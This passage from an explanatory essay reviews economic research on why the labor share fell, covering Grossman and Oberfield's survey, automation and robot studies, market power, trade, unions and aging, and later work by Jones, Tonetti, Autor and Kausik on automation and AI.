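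In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2022), the economists Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu make the replacement of workers central to their solution to the same puzzle. In their model, machines can take over more tasks from labor or become more productive at the tasks they already do. When σ is below one, these two kinds of progress push the labor share in opposite directions, which Jones and Liu call a "tug of war".

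A simplified case shows how this works. Let machines do a fraction β of all tasks, with each task equally important to production. If a machine costs R a year, measured in output, and does z units of work, then

capital share = β × (R/z)^(1 − σ)

If σ is 0.5, R/z is 0.64 and β is 0.5, the capital share is 40 percent. If machines take over more tasks and β rises to 0.6, the capital share rises to 48 percent. If machines then become 44 percent more productive, their tasks become cheaper, firms spend a smaller share of their budgets on them, and the capital share returns to 40 percent. Wages rise by 17 percent in the first step and by a third in the second, because firms can get as many machines as they want at the fixed price R.

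Jones and Liu showed that when the two kinds of progress are in balance, the economy can grow steadily and satisfy Uzawa's theorem even though all the progress takes place in capital. The theorem restricts how technology affects the economy as a whole, not what inventors improve. When machines take over tasks, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each, which works like labor-augmenting progress.

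In both theories, as in the simpler arithmetic, better machines tend to raise the labor share in the long run. Jones and Liu attribute a falling labor share to automation outpacing the improvement of existing machines, which can happen even if overall growth is fast. Grossman and his co-authors instead attribute it to slowing technical progress, and in their theory faster growth would raise the share again.

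## Why the labor share fell: the survey with Oberfield and the evidence on automation

The productivity slowdown was one of many explanations for the falling labor share. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2022) found more than 12,000 works on Google Scholar from the previous decade that mentioned both "labor share" and "decline". They reviewed the main explanations, including Grossman's own, and concluded that the effects economists had claimed easily added up to three or four times the actual fall.

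### How large was the fall?

In a VoxEU column about the survey, Grossman and Oberfield wrote that American workers had received 63 to 65 percent of income in the nonfarm business sector for more than a century. The share began to fall around 2000, reached about 56 percent in 2013 and was about 58 percent in 2020. The size and timing of the decline differ across measures, because statisticians have to decide what counts as income and whose income it is.

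A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her van and tools. Michael Elsby and colleagues attributed about a third of the apparent decline in the American labor share to the official method of splitting such incomes, together with a drop in the self-employed share of total hours worked. Looking only at corporations avoids this problem, but their owners have some freedom to report their pay as profit when that lowers their taxes. Matthew Smith and colleagues estimated that this relabeling lowered the corporate labor share by 1.6 percentage points.

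Depreciation matters because firms now own more software and computers, which wear out or go out of date quickly. If gross income is 100, wages are 60 and depreciation is 10, the labor share is 60 percent of gross income and 67 percent of net income, which excludes depreciation. If wages then fall to 57 and depreciation rises to 15, the gross share drops by three points but the net share is still 67 percent. In American data both shares have fallen since the 1980s, but the net share had been rising for decades before that, so its recent level is not unusual.

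American statisticians also used to treat software as an expense, like electricity, and now treat it as an investment. Suppose a firm spends 10 on software, has 100 left after paying for everything except labor, and pays 60 in wages. Its labor share was 60 percent under the old rule. Under the new rule, its value added is 110 and its labor share is about 55 percent. Housing causes a similar problem, because the national accounts count the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves as capital income, although most of it goes to people who live on wages.

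Grossman and Oberfield still accepted that the American labor share is well below its level in the 1970s and 1980s by any measure. For nonfinancial corporations, where housing is not an issue, it fell by 6 to 7 percentage points.

### Cheaper capital and robots

Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed the fall in the global labor share to cheaper capital goods and estimated σ at 1.25. With that value, a drop of roughly 25 percent in the price of capital goods accounts for about half of the fall. Grossman and Oberfield were doubtful because most studies put σ below one, and because the labor share had stayed steady when capital prices fell more slowly in the past. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short found that the correlation across countries between capital prices and labor shares disappeared when they selected the data differently or allowed for changes in interest rates.

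Research on robots measures automation more directly. Anders Humlum found that Danish firms that adopted robots increased their sales and total wage bill, but sales grew more, so workers received a smaller share of revenue. Studies of French and Spanish firms had similar results. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that German localities with more robots had slower growth in manufacturing jobs and faster growth in service jobs. Total employment did not suffer, but the labor share fell relative to other places.

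David Autor of MIT and Anna Salomons tried to estimate the effect of automation on whole economies. They studied industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007, using the productivity growth that each industry shared across countries as a proxy for automation. Labor shares fell more in industries where this productivity growth was faster. After adding the effects on suppliers, customers and the mix of industries, Autor and Salomons attributed to automation a fall of about 7 percentage points in the labor share, from an average of 67 percent. That is more than the decline in the global labor share since 1975, which Karabarbounis and Neiman put at about 5 points.

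### What comparisons between industries leave out

Grossman and Oberfield's main objection applies to this estimate and to much of the literature. Industries in one country hire from the same labor market, so comparing them cannot reveal a change in wages that affects them all. If w is the wage and r the cost of capital, a new technology has two effects:

% change in (labor share ÷ capital share) = direct effect at unchanged w and r + (1 − σ) × % change in w/r

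A comparison between industries picks up only the direct effect.

Suppose σ is 0.5, the labor share is 65 percent, and a new technology lets each worker do the work of 1.1 workers. At unchanged wages the labor share falls to 63.9 percent, because effective labor is cheaper and firms do not buy much more of it. If some industries benefit more than others, their labor shares fall by more, so an economist who compares industries will correctly find that the technology lowers the labor share in those that get it. But higher productivity also raises wages everywhere. If investors supply as much capital as firms want at the old return, wages eventually rise by the full 10 percent and the national labor share returns to 65 percent.

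Autor and Salomons's results look a lot like this example. When they regressed the labor share on productivity growth, the coefficient was −0.579. Grossman and Oberfield calculated that if all progress were labor-augmenting, with σ and the labor share both about 0.65, the coefficient would be (0.65 − 1)/0.65, or −0.54. The estimate is therefore about what one would expect if technology had no lasting effect on the national labor share. Automation may still have had an effect, but this evidence does not establish whether it did.

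Restrepo, in his review a year later, thought the wage adjustment mattered little in the case of automation. He cited his and Acemoglu's estimate that automation had raised the general level of wages by only 6 percent since 1980. In the formula above, with σ at 0.5 and the cost of capital unchanged, that increase restores about 0.7 points of the labor share. He also reported that robots, specialized software and machinery built for particular jobs explain half of the decline in the labor share across American industries from 1987 to 2016, even after allowing for markups, concentration and unions. This is still a comparison between industries, but if the effect on wages really was so small, it is stronger evidence about the national decline than Grossman and Oberfield's argument would suggest.

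### Market power, trade, unions and aging

Firms that charge more above their costs have a smaller share of revenue left for workers. In the survey's simplest formula

labor share = e/μ

where μ is the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit, and e is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1 percent more labor. Jan De Loecker and colleagues estimated from company accounts that the average American markup rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016, and concluded that this could explain the fall in the labor share. It would explain too much. With e unchanged, the formula takes a labor share of 65 percent down to 49 percent. James Traina found a much smaller rise in markups when he counted marketing and management among the costs that grow with sales.

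Simcha Barkai instead calculated profit as what is left after wages and a normal return on capital. He estimated that profits rose by 13.5 percentage points of value added between 1984 and 2014, while the shares of labor and capital both fell. He argued that the rising concentration of sales in fewer firms could account for most of the fall in the labor share. His figures depend heavily on the interest rate used as the normal return. The same method gives an even higher profit share for the years before interest rates jumped in the late 1970s, though few economists would say that firms had more market power then than today.

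Technology may itself cause concentration. Autor and another group of colleagues found faster productivity growth and more patents in industries that became more concentrated, which suggests that large "superstar" firms grew because they were better at using new technology. Grossman and Oberfield wrote that technology and market power might well both be responsible for the fall in the labor share.

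The evidence on trade is thin. Elsby and colleagues found that American industries more exposed to imports had larger falls in their labor shares between 1993 and 2010, but Autor's group found no such pattern for imports from China. The measure closest to "Trading Tasks" is how easily an industry's jobs can be moved abroad, and the labor share did not fall more in industries where this was easiest. Castro Vincenzi and Kleinman estimated that an industry with an average rise in the price of its imported materials lost 6.2 points of labor share relative to one with no rise. In Chang Sun's model, lower barriers to multinational firms account for 1.2 points of the fall in the labor share in the average country.

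Union membership in the American private sector fell from about a third of workers in the 1950s to 6 percent in 2019. Henry Farber and colleagues found that since 1929 states with more union members have tended to have higher labor shares. The link held when they looked only at membership changes caused by the 1935 law legalizing union organizing and by wartime rules that favored unions. The survey gives no figure for how much of the recent fall in the labor share this explains, and the timing fits poorly, since membership was already dropping quickly in the late 1970s. Employers could also have gained power because workers had fewer firms to choose from, but most studies find that concentration among local employers has fallen.

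Glover and Short attributed 59 percent of the American decline since 1980 to aging. Older workers change jobs less often, so their employers can pay them a smaller share of what they produce. Acemoglu and Restrepo connected aging with automation, because a shortage of middle-aged production workers gives firms a reason to buy robots. Grossman's slowdown theory, which works through longer schooling, also belongs in this group.

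### Why the claims add up to too much

The largest of these claims add up to well over 100 percent of the decline, although they cover different countries and periods. Grossman and Oberfield thought many studies were measuring the same cause at different stages. Cheaper computers, for example, may lead large firms to automate, take customers from smaller firms and then raise their prices. One economist attributes the resulting fall in labor's share to automation, another to concentration and a third to markups. All three may be right, but adding their estimates together would count the same effect more than once.

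Grossman and Oberfield also suspected publication bias. Economists were looking for reasons the labor share fell, so they had little incentive to study anything that might have raised it. If such forces added 10 percentage points, others could have subtracted 17 and left a net fall of 7. The published estimates could then all be correct and still add up to more than the decline.

Grossman and Oberfield did not expect the labor share to keep falling. It had been stable for a century even though the shares in individual industries changed a great deal, which suggested to them that something pushes the national share back. Possible causes include research aimed at saving expensive labor and the schooling response in Grossman's models. In their column, they were also somewhat reassured by the recovery after 2013. That recovery was weak evidence because it included a sharp spike in the pandemic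 year of 2020, and they acknowledged in the survey that the rise might be temporary.

### Evidence from 2026

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. They used a task model and asked ChatGPT what fraction of tasks different industries had automated at different dates. Their results suggest that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, there would have been essentially no growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that more capital and labor cannot explain.) Yet workers received 65 percent of income on average over those years. This supports the survey's caution, because it means a lot of automation can happen without a comparable fall in the labor share.

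Jones and Tonetti also found that the share of income going to owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent, even though computing power has increased enormously. Payments for computers therefore cannot explain capital's larger share since 2000. Computers may still have lowered the labor share indirectly, by helping firms automate with other equipment or gain market power.

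They also simulated three future paths. In one, capital eventually receives all income; in another, labor does, because people keep a few essential tasks; and in the third, the shares stay constant. Output per person is nearly the same in all three for 75 years, so the speed of growth would be little help in predicting the labor share. In their main simulation, output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would be if growth stayed constant, and 19 percent higher in 2060. They call the numbers very preliminary, and the simulation bases its pace of automation on the past, which AI could exceed.

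A falling labor share is also less clearly bad for workers than much of this literature assumes. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) noted that the average wage equals the labor share times output per hour, so if machines are plentiful, giving them more tasks can raise wages by increasing output more than it lowers the share. They proved that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share that maximizes the average wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. They estimated that the labor share is above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied, and that its fall produced about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

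The theorem is more convincing than the estimates. In the simplest version of their model, where σ is one,

wage = λ × A × k^(1 − λ)

where λ is the labor share, k is capital per hour and A is productivity. If A stays fixed, a lower λ raises the wage only when ln k is greater than 1/λ, or about 1.7 when λ is 0.6. With capital of $250 per hour, ln k is 5.5 and the wage rises. Measured in thousands of dollars, the same capital is 0.25, ln k is −1.4 and the wage falls. An estimate whose sign depends on the units of measurement is not a reliable guide to policy.

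Autor and Kausik did not try to divide the decline among its causes, so their paper does not change the survey's conclusion about automation. But it does make the cause more important. They noted that if the labor share fell because firms gained market power, wages would be lower with no offsetting gain in productivity.

### *Robots and AI* and Grossman's statements on AI

Grossman has sounded more certain about automation elsewhere. In the introduction to their edited volume *Robots and AI*, Ing and Grossman (2023) wrote that automation has "undoubtedly contributed" to the fall in the labor share, and cited the survey as support. (The book came out in June 2022 with a copyright date of 2023.) The survey, however, treats automation as a plausible cause whose effect on the national labor share nobody has yet measured well.

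The editors quoted predictions that machines threaten 36 percent of employment in Finland and 47 percent in the United States, but noted that studies of individual tasks are less alarming, with one finding that only about 9 percent of occupations in rich countries are highly vulnerable. They considered the net effect on employment uncertain and expected skilled workers to gain relative to less-skilled ones. They thought AI would make it easier to sell services abroad, and mentioned a translation tool that raised exports on one online platform by 17.5 percent. In general terms, they advised governments to welcome robots and AI, help workers through the adjustment and make sure that the technology serves people.

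The chapters are by other economists, who do not all agree. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that French firms that automated gained customers and hired more people. According to the editors' summary, they also reported that most firm-level studies find no fall in the labor share where firms automate. That is hard to reconcile with the Danish, French and Spanish studies in the survey. Ing and Rui Zhang found that Indonesian firms that imported robots paid higher wages, but a smaller share of their revenue went to workers.

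Alessandra Bonfiglioli and colleagues modeled automation and offshoring together. In their model, a robot that replaces a foreign worker always benefits workers at home because it brings back part of production, but a robot that replaces a domestic worker may not. In American data, imported robots eliminated fewer jobs in areas more exposed to offshoring.

Taiji Furusawa, Shoki Kusaka and Yoichi Sugita simulated a world where robots do low-skilled work and AI does high-skilled work. Better robots widened wage gaps in most countries and better AI narrowed them. In the simulation, AI had little effect on labor markets outside Germany and Japan, largely because they estimated it to be a poor substitute for skilled workers. That estimate is from before language models began taking over parts of software engineering, so it probably understates what AI can replace now.

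Grossman's comments on AI are brief. In the VoxEU column, he and Oberfield wrote that recent advances in information technology and AI "might be more capital-biased" than earlier progress, which would make them more likely to change the labor share. *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Ing and Grossman 2025), a policy brief for the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia, mostly repeats the book's findings. It recommends that workers be trained in digital skills and that countries pool money and expertise to develop AI faster.

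Neither the book's introduction nor the brief discusses AI safety or how governments should regulate AI, apart from the appeals for "human-centric" technology and a remark in the introduction that AI raises concerns about privacy "and possibly much worse". His research still focuses on trade. Princeton University's *Recent Articles* page for him, which runs to August 2025, lists no paper on AI. Its latest entry is an article with Alan Sykes on international rules for industrial subsidies.
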